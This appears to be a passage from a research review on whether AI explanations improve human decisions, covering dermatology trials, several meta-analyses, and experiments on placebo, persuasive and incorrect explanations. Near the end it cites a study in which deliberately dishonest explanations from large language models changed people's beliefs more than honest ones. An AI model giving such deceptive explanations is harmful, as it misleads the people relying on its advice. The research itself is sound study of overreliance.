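A heat map of a skin lesion can mislead a dermatologist even when it highlights a sensible area. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, argue that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in that area will assume the AI used that feature, although the map shows only which area influenced the AI's diagnosis. Colin and colleagues described the same problem with photographs of foxes.

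Chanda and colleagues tried to close the gap by building the explanation into the model. Dermatologists marked features such as grey patterns and white lines on 3,611 images, and the researchers trained a network to detect them. The system diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features, and otherwise diagnosed a harmless mole. It then named the features and outlined where it found them, so dermatologists could look for each one themselves. The explanations used dermatologists' vocabulary, but the system still produced them without regard to who was reading.

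The 116 participants, nearly all dermatologists, judged the same images three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation.

| | Alone | AI-only advice | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

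The AI's diagnosis alone significantly improved clinicians' accuracy, but adding the explanation did not improve it further. Even with explanations, clinicians scored below the AI's balanced accuracy of 81%. Explanations significantly increased agreement with the AI overall. The increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not significant, but its 95% interval ran from a 1.2-point fall to a 10.9-point rise, so the study can't rule out a sizeable increase in overreliance.

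The explanations had a much clearer effect on how clinicians felt. Their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the AI's diagnoses by about 18%. For melanomas but not for moles, trust was slightly higher when the AI's reasons overlapped with those the clinician had given when working alone. Such overlap can be reassuring even when the clinician and the AI have made the same mistake.

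Unlike the AI-only version, the explained version also showed clinicians whether the evidence for a feature was strong or weak, so the comparison combines the effects of an explanation and a confidence rating. Explanations do not always raise clinicians' trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* found a significant positive association between the two in four of seven studies of medical imaging.

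In a follow-up, explanations did improve accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to judge 16 images each, first with the AI's advice alone and later with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a significant gain. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

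The researchers suggest that the results differed from the earlier study because the new AI was more accurate, participants saw only its most confident explanation instead of all of them, and they no longer had to rate their trust and confidence after each image. But the dermatologists always saw the explanations on their second look at the same images, so practice may account for part of the gain. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because studies in radiology have found that doctors have limited memory for medical images.

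The follow-up also tracked where dermatologists looked. Their gaze stopped on more points when they saw explanations. The average rose from 14.2 to 16.7 when they agreed with the AI and from 19.6 to 22.7 when they disagreed. They probably read the explanations, although a fuller screen also gives people more to look at. Eye tracking can't show whether they tested the AI's reasons or just read them.

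### Experience and specialist knowledge

The dermatology studies differ on who benefits from explanations. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin lesions under magnification) gained slightly more. Those who rarely used it had the highest accuracy with AI advice but no explanations, and their accuracy fell the most when they saw explanations. Chanda and colleagues think clinicians who already knew the descriptive terms could make better use of them.

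The 2025 study found no such relationship, but it measured experience in years of work as a dermatologist. A dermatologist can work for many years while rarely using dermoscopy, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Job titles can be a poor measure of skill too. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, qualified radiographers were not significantly more accurate than students, possibly because many had only recently qualified.

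When the AI's advice was right, radiologists benefited more from boxes than from typical examples only if the AI reported low confidence, and other doctors only if it reported high confidence. The researchers suggest that the other doctors were especially swayed by a precise box combined with high reported confidence, while radiologists were especially sceptical of a typical example combined with low reported confidence.

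Specialist knowledge may help more when clinicians do some of the checking themselves. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested a system that finds X-rays relevant to the current case and leaves clinicians to judge whether those X-rays show the same disease. If the system retrieves the wrong images, a clinician who knows the disease can notice the mismatch. The method raised accuracy on chest X-rays, particularly for radiologists with low confidence in their diagnosis.

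*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied radiologists using AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions but not how the AI got from those lesions to a cancer stage. A radiologist could therefore confirm every highlighted lesion and still accept the wrong stage.

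## What the pooled results show

The experiments described so far had differing results. Heat maps made factory workers more accurate, highlighted words made no measurable difference to people judging toxic comments, and the evidence from clinicians was mixed. A meta-analysis combines such results into an average and estimates how much they vary around it.

The analyst first converts each comparison to a standardised mean difference. For example, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for a 2021 experiment in which Alufaisan and colleagues asked people to predict incomes. People were right 73% of the time when they saw the AI's prediction with a rule explaining it, and 70% when they saw only the prediction. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 10.6 points, so the standardised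 difference is 3 / 10.6, or 0.28. The analyst then averages these differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In all the meta-analyses in this section, the analysts assume that the true effect differs from study to study. Each result is therefore an average over different effects, and the effect in any one setting may be quite different.

### An early estimate from nine papers

Schemmer and colleagues found 393 papers, of which nine met their criteria. All nine used a classification task, reported average accuracy and assigned different people to different conditions. Six of them allowed AI advice with an explanation to be compared with AI advice alone, for a total of 11 comparisons and 999 participants.

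On average, explanations improved performance by 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The data were therefore compatible with a small harm, no effect or a modest benefit. Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which showed that the true effect in another study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. The average was therefore of almost no use for predicting what a new experiment would find.

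The 11 results ranged from −0.55, for rules that explained predictions about reoffending, to 1.36, for similar past cases shown to people choosing insulin doses, though only 15 people saw those cases. Two of the comparisons tested confidence scores, which Schemmer and colleagues counted as explanations. They excluded the beer-review experiment from this part of the analysis because its baseline showed a confidence score with the prediction, so by their definition it had no AI-only condition.

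People given advice with explanations did better than people working alone by 0.59. The advantage was 0.72 for text and 0.01 for tables of facts. These figures combine the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice, and the result for tables came from only two papers, so the difference is weak evidence that explanations work better with text.

### A small gain over AI-only advice

Haag's 2026 meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covers 27 papers reporting 33 studies. Eight of Schemmer's nine papers are among them, so it updates the earlier estimate rather than independently confirming it. Haag left out forward simulation and experiments that showed explanations only after the task. Haag also left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice could affect their later scores.

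| Comparison | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice and AI-only advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| *Low risk of bias only* | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| *Some concerns about bias* | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| *High risk of bias* | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| *Feature attributions only* | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
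| *Example-based explanations only* | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| *Counterfactuals and rules only* | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The italicized rows break down the comparison with AI-only advice, which included 7,706 participants. Most of the benefit of explained advice evidently comes from the advice itself.

Multiplying a standardised difference by the spread of individual scores converts it back into accuracy. If the spread is six percentage points, a difference of 0.09 equals about half a point, or roughly one more correct decision in every 185, and the interval runs from almost nothing to about one point. Schemmer and colleagues list spreads of about five to twelve points for their 11 comparisons, so on some tasks 0.09 would equal a full point.

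The spread depends partly on the length of the test. If someone is right 80% of the time, their score will vary by about nine points between sets of 20 cases through luck alone, but by less than six points between sets of 50. The same gain in accuracy therefore produces a smaller standardised difference in a shorter test. Half a point is only a rough conversion for this reason, but 0.09 would not be a large improvement with any plausible spread.

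Even this small average may be too high, because the estimated benefit rose with the studies' risk of bias. Haag used a standard checklist for randomised trials and rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk. The differences in estimated benefit between these three groups were statistically significant. The main problems were missing details about how researchers assigned people to conditions, participants dropped after assignment, and the lack of a published analysis plan.

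Without the four high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and its interval, −0.01 to 0.15, included zero. The statistical significance of the overall result therefore depends on the weakest studies. Those studies supplied only nine of the 68 comparisons, however, and may have used tasks on which explanations really help more. The most trustworthy estimate, from the low-risk studies, is 0.05, or about a third of a percentage point assuming the same spread. Even the top of their interval corresponds to less than one percentage point.

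Feature attributions, the most relevant type here, had a statistically significant benefit of 0.11, and no other type had a significant one. The differences between the types were well within what chance could produce, so this doesn't show that attributions work better. Haag concludes that the type of explanation alone cannot account for the varied results, and suggests that they depend on how well an explanation suits the task. That suggestion comes from a theory about charts and tables, and the meta-analysis did not test it.

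The results varied about twice as much as sampling error alone would predict. When Haag removed five unusual comparisons, most of the excess variation disappeared and the average barely changed, at 0.10. Large effects in either direction therefore seem to be exceptions. The pool includes a 2023 experiment in which explanations substantially helped people identify cities from street photographs, and a lending experiment from the same year in which LIME scores sometimes led people to follow wrong predictions and do worse.

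The pooled average has three limitations. Haag treated a bare prediction and a prediction with a confidence score as the same baseline, so part of the 0.09 could come from explanations that only conveyed the model's confidence. The pool also leaves out some of the most informative work with professionals, including the 2024 circuit-board experiment and the studies of chest X-rays and skin lesions described above. Finally, Haag pooled only accuracy, which can stay the same while people accept more of the AI's errors, so an average near zero is not evidence that explanations leave overreliance unchanged.

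### Comparison with the better of human and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asked whether people and AI together outperform whichever of them is better alone. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

This meta-analysis covers 106 experiments, each with its own participants, reported in 74 papers. Descriptions of it give its size as either 74 or 106 studies, depending on whether they refer to papers or experiments. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so together they produced 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is the standardised difference in performance between the human and AI together and the better of the two alone.

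On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people alone by 0.64, although Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers had published favourable results of this kind more often than unfavourable ones. On tasks where people chose between set options, the combinations did worse than the better of the two by 0.27. On tasks where people created something, such as a text, the combinations did better by 0.19, but the interval (−0.09 to 0.48) included zero.

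The result also depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. A 2023 experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
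| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, task knowledge both improves people's own answers and helps them recognise the AI's mistakes. The data can't confirm this, since the tasks also differed in other ways.

The AI's explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and neither did displaying the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to focus less on both and instead study how to divide work between people and AI.

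Vaccaro and colleagues' finding is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's because they compared effect sizes with and without explanations, often from different experiments. If researchers tended to add explanations when the task was hard or the AI was much better than people, this comparison could have missed a real benefit. Haag compared people who saw explanations with people in the same study who did not. Both analyses still indicate that any average benefit is small.

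Vaccaro and colleagues also expected the effect of explanations to depend on other features of an experiment, but they had too few studies to test such combinations. A later team reanalysed their data to examine one combination.

### Outcome feedback

Outcome feedback, which tells participants the correct answer after each case, could make explanations more useful by showing people which ones tend to accompany mistakes. For example, if participants repeatedly saw the beer-review model highlight a sarcastic compliment and then learned that its answer was wrong, they could start to distrust that pattern. Without feedback, the same highlights might only make the prediction look well supported.

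Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-examined the 370 effect sizes and recorded whether each experiment had given people a chance to learn. A typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and they supplied 98 of the effect sizes.

The table shows how the combination compared with the better of human and AI alone, with 95% intervals in brackets.

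| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Combinations with explanations but no feedback clearly fell short. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive, but its interval included zero. The two estimates differed by 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. There was no evidence that feedback mattered when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is, though they describe their reanalysis as "by no means definitive".

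None of the papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or go without it, so those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways that helped people work with an AI. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding to the analysis each factor that Vaccaro and colleagues had studied, and the direction of the pattern did not change. But the estimate for explanations with feedback comes from 24 effect sizes in only five papers, too few to separate the effect of feedback from everything else those papers had in common.

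The experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021) are among the five, and they don't support the proposed reading. Everyone who judged beer reviews with the AI got feedback, and those who saw explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The reanalysis counts this as a success for explanations with feedback. But people who saw the AI's confidence and no explanations did just as well, so the explanations cannot have caused the success. A more likely reason is that the researchers chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so each could correct the other.

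Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the two alone shows whether the combination succeeded, but not whether the explanation contributed. The experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, also among the five, can show whether it did because one condition gave participants AI advice and feedback without an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that, compared with this condition, adding rules as explanations improved income predictions by 0.28, with an interval that included zero, and worsened predictions about reoffending by 0.55. If feedback were enough to make explanations useful, both effects should have been positive.

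The comparison between the bottom two rows of the table has a similar weakness. A single image-classification paper, in which participants received feedback but no explanations, contributed 48 effect sizes. The apparent advantage of adding explanations to feedback is therefore partly a difference between papers that used different tasks.

Feedback could still be necessary for explanations to help, even if it isn't sufficient. People may also need more than the 50 cases that the beer-review participants saw. Berger and colleagues looked at three papers that tracked performance from case to case, and found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Most papers reported only an average over all cases, which would hide late improvement.

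A direct test would randomise both explanations and feedback, giving four groups. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should raise accuracy more in the groups with feedback than in those without.

Even a positive result would help only some of the people who oversee AI. Berger and colleagues point out that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. A factory worker may find out within minutes that a circuit board was faulty, but a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

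### Differences between readers

These meta-analyses almost exclusively cover audience-agnostic explanations. Haag's summaries of the 27 papers describe highlighted words, heat maps, rules, similar cases and counterfactuals, but no explanation that a program fitted to what a particular reader knew or believed. In a 2021 experiment, some participants could change the details of a case and see how the prediction changed. They could explore whatever puzzled them, but the program had no representation of what that was.

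Four of the effect sizes that Berger and colleagues coded come from systems that had learned from past data when to offer advice. This learning is closer to a user model, but it determined whether people received advice, not how a program explained it. Almost no study in these pools varied whether the program producing the explanations had a user model, so the averages can't show how much one would add or whether the lack of one is why the benefit is so small.

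The pooled results show little about which readers benefit from the explanations that researchers tested. Haag could not examine the effect of people's knowledge of AI or their trust in it, because most of the studies did not report either. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but a label such as "doctor" or "crowdworker" doesn't indicate what a person knows about the case.

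The same average can also conceal very different effects on individuals. Suppose one explanation raises everyone's accuracy by half a percentage point. Another raises it by four points for half of its readers, who lacked the information it gave them, and lowers it by three points for the other half, whom it misled. Both have an average benefit of half a point, or about 0.08 in standardised units if the standard deviation is six points. A program that showed the second explanation only to the readers it helped would raise average accuracy by two points. Selecting readers would gain nothing with the first explanation, because it helps everyone equally.

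## Why explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice

Explanations increased acceptance of wrong advice among crowdworkers judging beer reviews, optometrists deciding on glaucoma referrals and, in some cases, doctors reading chest X-rays. Haste or boredom can't fully account for this, because people who ignore an explanation should accept wrong advice about as often as people who never saw one. People must be taking something from the explanations that makes wrong advice look better, but researchers disagree about what it is.

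### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, regardless of the explanation's content. The idea comes from an experiment at a library photocopier, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of other people and copy five pages. About 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which only restates the request, 93% agreed.

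Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in a mock diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She liked salad least and wanted to avoid it if this did not affect the result too much. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and the third saw real explanations of what the app calculated and how certain it was.

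| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Groups of ten are too small for firm conclusions, and Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing them statistically. The lunch placebo also included a claim that people would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason adds nothing, but the claim of a best result matters a great deal if the mother will eat salad only when it makes a difference. Lai and Tan's randomly highlighted words also raised acceptance, and they are better evidence because they included no such claim.

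Other experiments count against a pure placebo effect. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. After seeing predictions from a simulated AI that was right half the time, participants could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw bogus explanations, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

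The bogus explanations did not make people more likely to switch to the AI's answer. With or without them, people switched in about 8% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. When their own answer was right, people with explanations switched to the wrong one 7% of the time, compared with 9% for people without explanations. People with explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, although only 31 people answered that questionnaire. A placebo effect would have been hard to detect in this test, because people had already committed to an answer and hardly anyone changed it.

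Poor explanations can also make an AI look worse. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In a University of Twente thesis, Papenmeier found that nonsensical explanations could lower trust, and that meaningful ones did not mislead people into trusting a bad classifier. So people probably take an explanation as a sign of competence only if they find it plausible.

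### Persuasive explanations

If acceptance depends on plausibility, more persuasive explanations might raise it further. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. In the study, 320 crowdworkers predicted either whether people earned above a certain income or whether students passed a course. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

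The predictions came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation that the researchers had told the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The instructions described the case and the style but not the reader, so these explanations were audience-agnostic.

Only the neutral explanations led people to follow the AI significantly more often than predictions alone did. The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would have a larger effect, but the increase with persuasive explanations was of borderline significance. The extreme ones had less effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

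Marusich and colleagues then split the results by whether the AI was right. Participants who saw only the prediction followed right advice more often than wrong advice. With explanations, reliance on wrong advice rose at least as much as reliance on right advice, so people became worse at telling the two apart. This analysis was exploratory, and the accuracy result can't confirm it. If a model is right 70% of the time, following both its right and wrong advice five percentage points more often would raise accuracy by only two points, a gain the experiment could easily have missed.

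The experiment had no placebo group either, so it can't separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of its content. Even an accurate explanation can be a good argument for a wrong prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a student will pass a course, based on the student's well-educated parents and many hours of study. A reader shown those facts would have good reason to agree, even if the student actually failed.

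*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes the resulting dilemma, which is that a poor explanation of a wrong answer can alert people to the mistake, while a credible one can lead them to accept it. People in that study who trusted the AI more also performed worse. The effect may also depend on the reader. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations seemed most convincing to people with no prior experience with AI, whether or not the AI's suggestion was right.

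### The cost of checking

Readers could resist a plausible explanation by checking it, but checking takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice people make by weighing costs and benefits, and that it isn't an unavoidable bias. In a simplified version of their argument, checking is worthwhile when

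(1 − p) × q × r > c

Here p is the chance that the AI is right, q is the chance that a check turns a wrong answer into a right one, r is the reward for a right answer, and c is the cost of the effort. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a right answer earns 50 cents, and checks always work. Checking is then worth up to 10 cents per case. If the AI is right 95% of the time, checking is worth only 2.5 cents, so people have less reason to check a more accurate model. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by making it easier or more reliable.

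Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 crowdworkers in total. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In the first study, highlighted paths made no clear difference to overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. They reduced overreliance on 50 by 50 mazes, and also raised accuracy there in an exploratory analysis. People can solve a small maze by eye, so they gain little from a highlighted path. Tracing the path through a large maze takes much less work than searching for the exit.

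The explanation also had to be easy to follow. In the second study, some participants got the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which they had to map onto the maze themselves. They overrelied on the AI more than people who saw highlighted paths, and about as much as people who saw no explanation.

In the fourth study, participants accepted less wrong advice when they were paid more for correct answers. They earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. By the formula, a perfect check was worth at most 0.2 cents at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. In the fifth study, participants gave up more pay to get explanations for medium mazes than for easy ones, and more for highlighted paths than for written ones. These sums were tiny, because participants could earn at most ten cents per maze.

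The third study tested how far overreliance could fall. One version of the explanation turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The result shows that people reject advice when they can see that it is wrong. But a program that can detect the crossing can also detect that its answer is wrong and could withdraw it, and this kind of explanation can't reveal errors that the program can't detect.

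The theory accounts well for explanations that fail to help, but not for those that do harm. A person who decides not to read an explanation still has the AI's prediction, so overreliance should stay the same, as it did with the written paths. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations didn't help in Bansal and colleagues' experiments because the reviews were too easy to judge without them and the arguments about the law questions were too hard to follow. Either problem could remove the benefit, but neither explains why overreliance rose on the beer reviews and the law questions. The two accounts may be compatible, since people who don't check an answer go by a quick impression of it, and a plausible explanation improves that impression.

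### Making people think first

If quick impressions are part of the problem, people should accept less wrong advice when something makes them think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 crowdworkers in *To Trust or to Think*. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each.

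Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. To make the others think first, the researchers had them either answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice after a prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
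| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Participants could have caught these errors by comparing the list with the photograph. Each time the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so that ingredient, such as the rice, was missing from the list. People without AI picked the right ingredient in about half of these cases, but those who were shown the explained advice right away almost never did.

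Making people think reduced overreliance without raising overall accuracy. The averages imply that people who were made to think were right on about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for those who saw the advice immediately. That loss would have cancelled most of the gain from catching the AI's errors. No group saw the AI's advice without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the overreliance came from the explanations.

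Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Preference was also a poor predictor of performance in the earlier experiment with plates of food.

The benefit varied between people. A short questionnaire measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking. Among those who enjoyed it more, prompts to think raised success at the whole task, including choosing a replacement, from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured the same trait and found no clear sign that it changed the effect of explanations on their hardest mazes.

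### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Prompting people to think helps only if they can then find out whether the advice is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They compare suitable tasks to NP-complete problems, where a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a quick way to find one. Finding a way through a maze can take a long search, but a person can check a highlighted path just by following it. With an explanation like this, people can accept right answers quickly and save their effort for the cases where the AI fails. The person and the AI together could then outperform either one alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

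Feature attributions rarely let readers check whether a prediction is correct. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and gives most weight to age and past convictions, the reader learns what influenced the model but can't tell from this whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld add that weights which match people's expectations can strengthen a belief they already hold, while people often find it convenient to explain away weights that don't. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to decisions, since even a perfectly faithful list of weights doesn't show whether the prediction is correct.

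Their evidence is a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. By their count, explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five, including the mazes, trivia questions and questions about long texts. People and AI together outperformed either alone in all five. In the other 24 comparisons, they did so in only three, and in those three, people did as well when shown only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

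The perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations as verifiable or not after the results were public. They also acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. Two of the five successful studies used interactive explanations, which may have helped for reasons other than verifiability. An explanation can also be better at confirming right answers than at exposing wrong ones. If a highlighted path to an exit crosses a wall, the path is invalid, but another path to the same exit may exist.

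Later experiments support the general idea but show that verifiability depends on more than the type of explanation. Factory workers could check heat maps of circuit boards by eye, but heat maps of lungs were probably harder for radiologists to check. Fok and Weld classed the written arguments about law questions in the 2021 experiments as unverifiable, but in 2026 ChatGPT-5's explanations of such questions helped students outperform ChatGPT-5 itself. An explanation that one reader can check in seconds may be useless to another who lacks the relevant knowledge.

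### Wrong explanations beside right advice

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, isolated the effect of incorrect explanations by giving correct advice every time. Their 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the incorrect ones linked features visible in the photograph to the wrong style. Afterwards, participants classified more buildings without help and described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

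| | No AI | AI-only advice | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with support | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy afterwards, without support | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

Because the AI was never wrong, the accuracy of each of the three groups with advice equals the share of advice it accepted. People accepted significantly less advice with incorrect explanations than with correct ones. If explanations worked only as a sign of competence, both kinds should have had the same effect, so at least some participants must have read the explanations and acted on their content.

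Spitzer and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that incorrect explanations damage people's skills. While they had support, people who saw incorrect explanations were not significantly less accurate than people who got AI-only advice. In the final test, they did better than they had before the experiment, and the nine-point gap between the two explanation groups was not significant. However, they described the styles significantly worse than the AI-only group did, which suggests that they had learned some false rules.

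Learning false rules could make someone worse at catching the AI's later mistakes. A reader who has learned to associate a Georgian feature with Art Deco may not notice when the AI confuses the two styles. The experiment didn't test this, because it included no wrong advice.

Other experiments suggest that people act on the content of misleading explanations. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) found that misleading explanations influenced people solving logic puzzles even when the AI's advice was accurate. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deliberately dishonest explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

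### Judgements of fairness

An explanation can also make a model look fair or biased, which can affect whether people accept its advice. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked people to infer occupations from short biographies. Participants saw an AI's recommendation with highlighted words, and could override it. Some explanations highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others highlighted gendered words, such as "he" or "she".

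McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gendered words, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than those made after job-related words were highlighted. A highlighted "she" suggests that gender influenced the model, but it doesn't show that the recommendation is wrong or what the right answer is.

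Job-related highlights, by contrast, made the recommendations look legitimate, so people relied on the AI more, including when its errors matched gender stereotypes. For example, if a model mistook a female professor for a schoolteacher and highlighted only the word "schools", a reviewer would see a sensible reason and might let the mistake stand. Such explanations could reassure an employer that its reviewers are guarding against discrimination even as the reviewers approve more stereotyped errors.

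### Long sessions of quick tasks

Zhang, Tong and colleagues argued in 2023 that the experiments themselves may produce overreliance, because participants make a long series of quick decisions and become complacent. In many of the experiments, participants judged dozens of items in a row, such as beer reviews or online comments, and had little to lose from a mistake.

People also follow wrong advice in short sessions, so session length can't be the whole cause. The physicians in the 2022 study of chest X-rays judged only eight cases each, yet they were usually wrong when the advice was wrong. Explanations can also help in long sessions, as heat maps did for the factory workers across 200 circuit boards.

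The objection also does not easily explain differences between people who saw explanations and people who saw only predictions. Both groups usually work through equally long sessions, so complacency could account for a difference only if it changed how people use explanations. Participants might study the first few explanations carefully and later only notice that one is there. Researchers could test this by varying both session length and the presence of explanations, or by comparing early cases with late ones.

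Low stakes probably inflate the overreliance rates, since people accepted fewer wrong answers about mazes when they earned more for right ones. Forced choices may inflate them too. A fact-checker who is unsure can usually look for more evidence, but most experiments require an answer on the spot, though the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) let people choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. A rate of 64% in an online experiment is therefore a poor estimate of how often a professional would accept an AI's mistakes. Complacency is still a realistic danger in jobs that consist of long runs of quick decisions, such as content moderation and factory inspection.

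### Which causes a user model could address

Some of these problems depend little on who the reader is. People who lack the time or motivation to check advice need more time, or more reason to get the answer right. Someone who anchors on the AI's answer may benefit from making a decision before seeing it, and an interface can require everyone to do this. A user model might improve on a uniform rule by predicting who would benefit from a prompt to think, but the differences Buçinca and colleagues found between participants were too inconsistent to show how much this would help.

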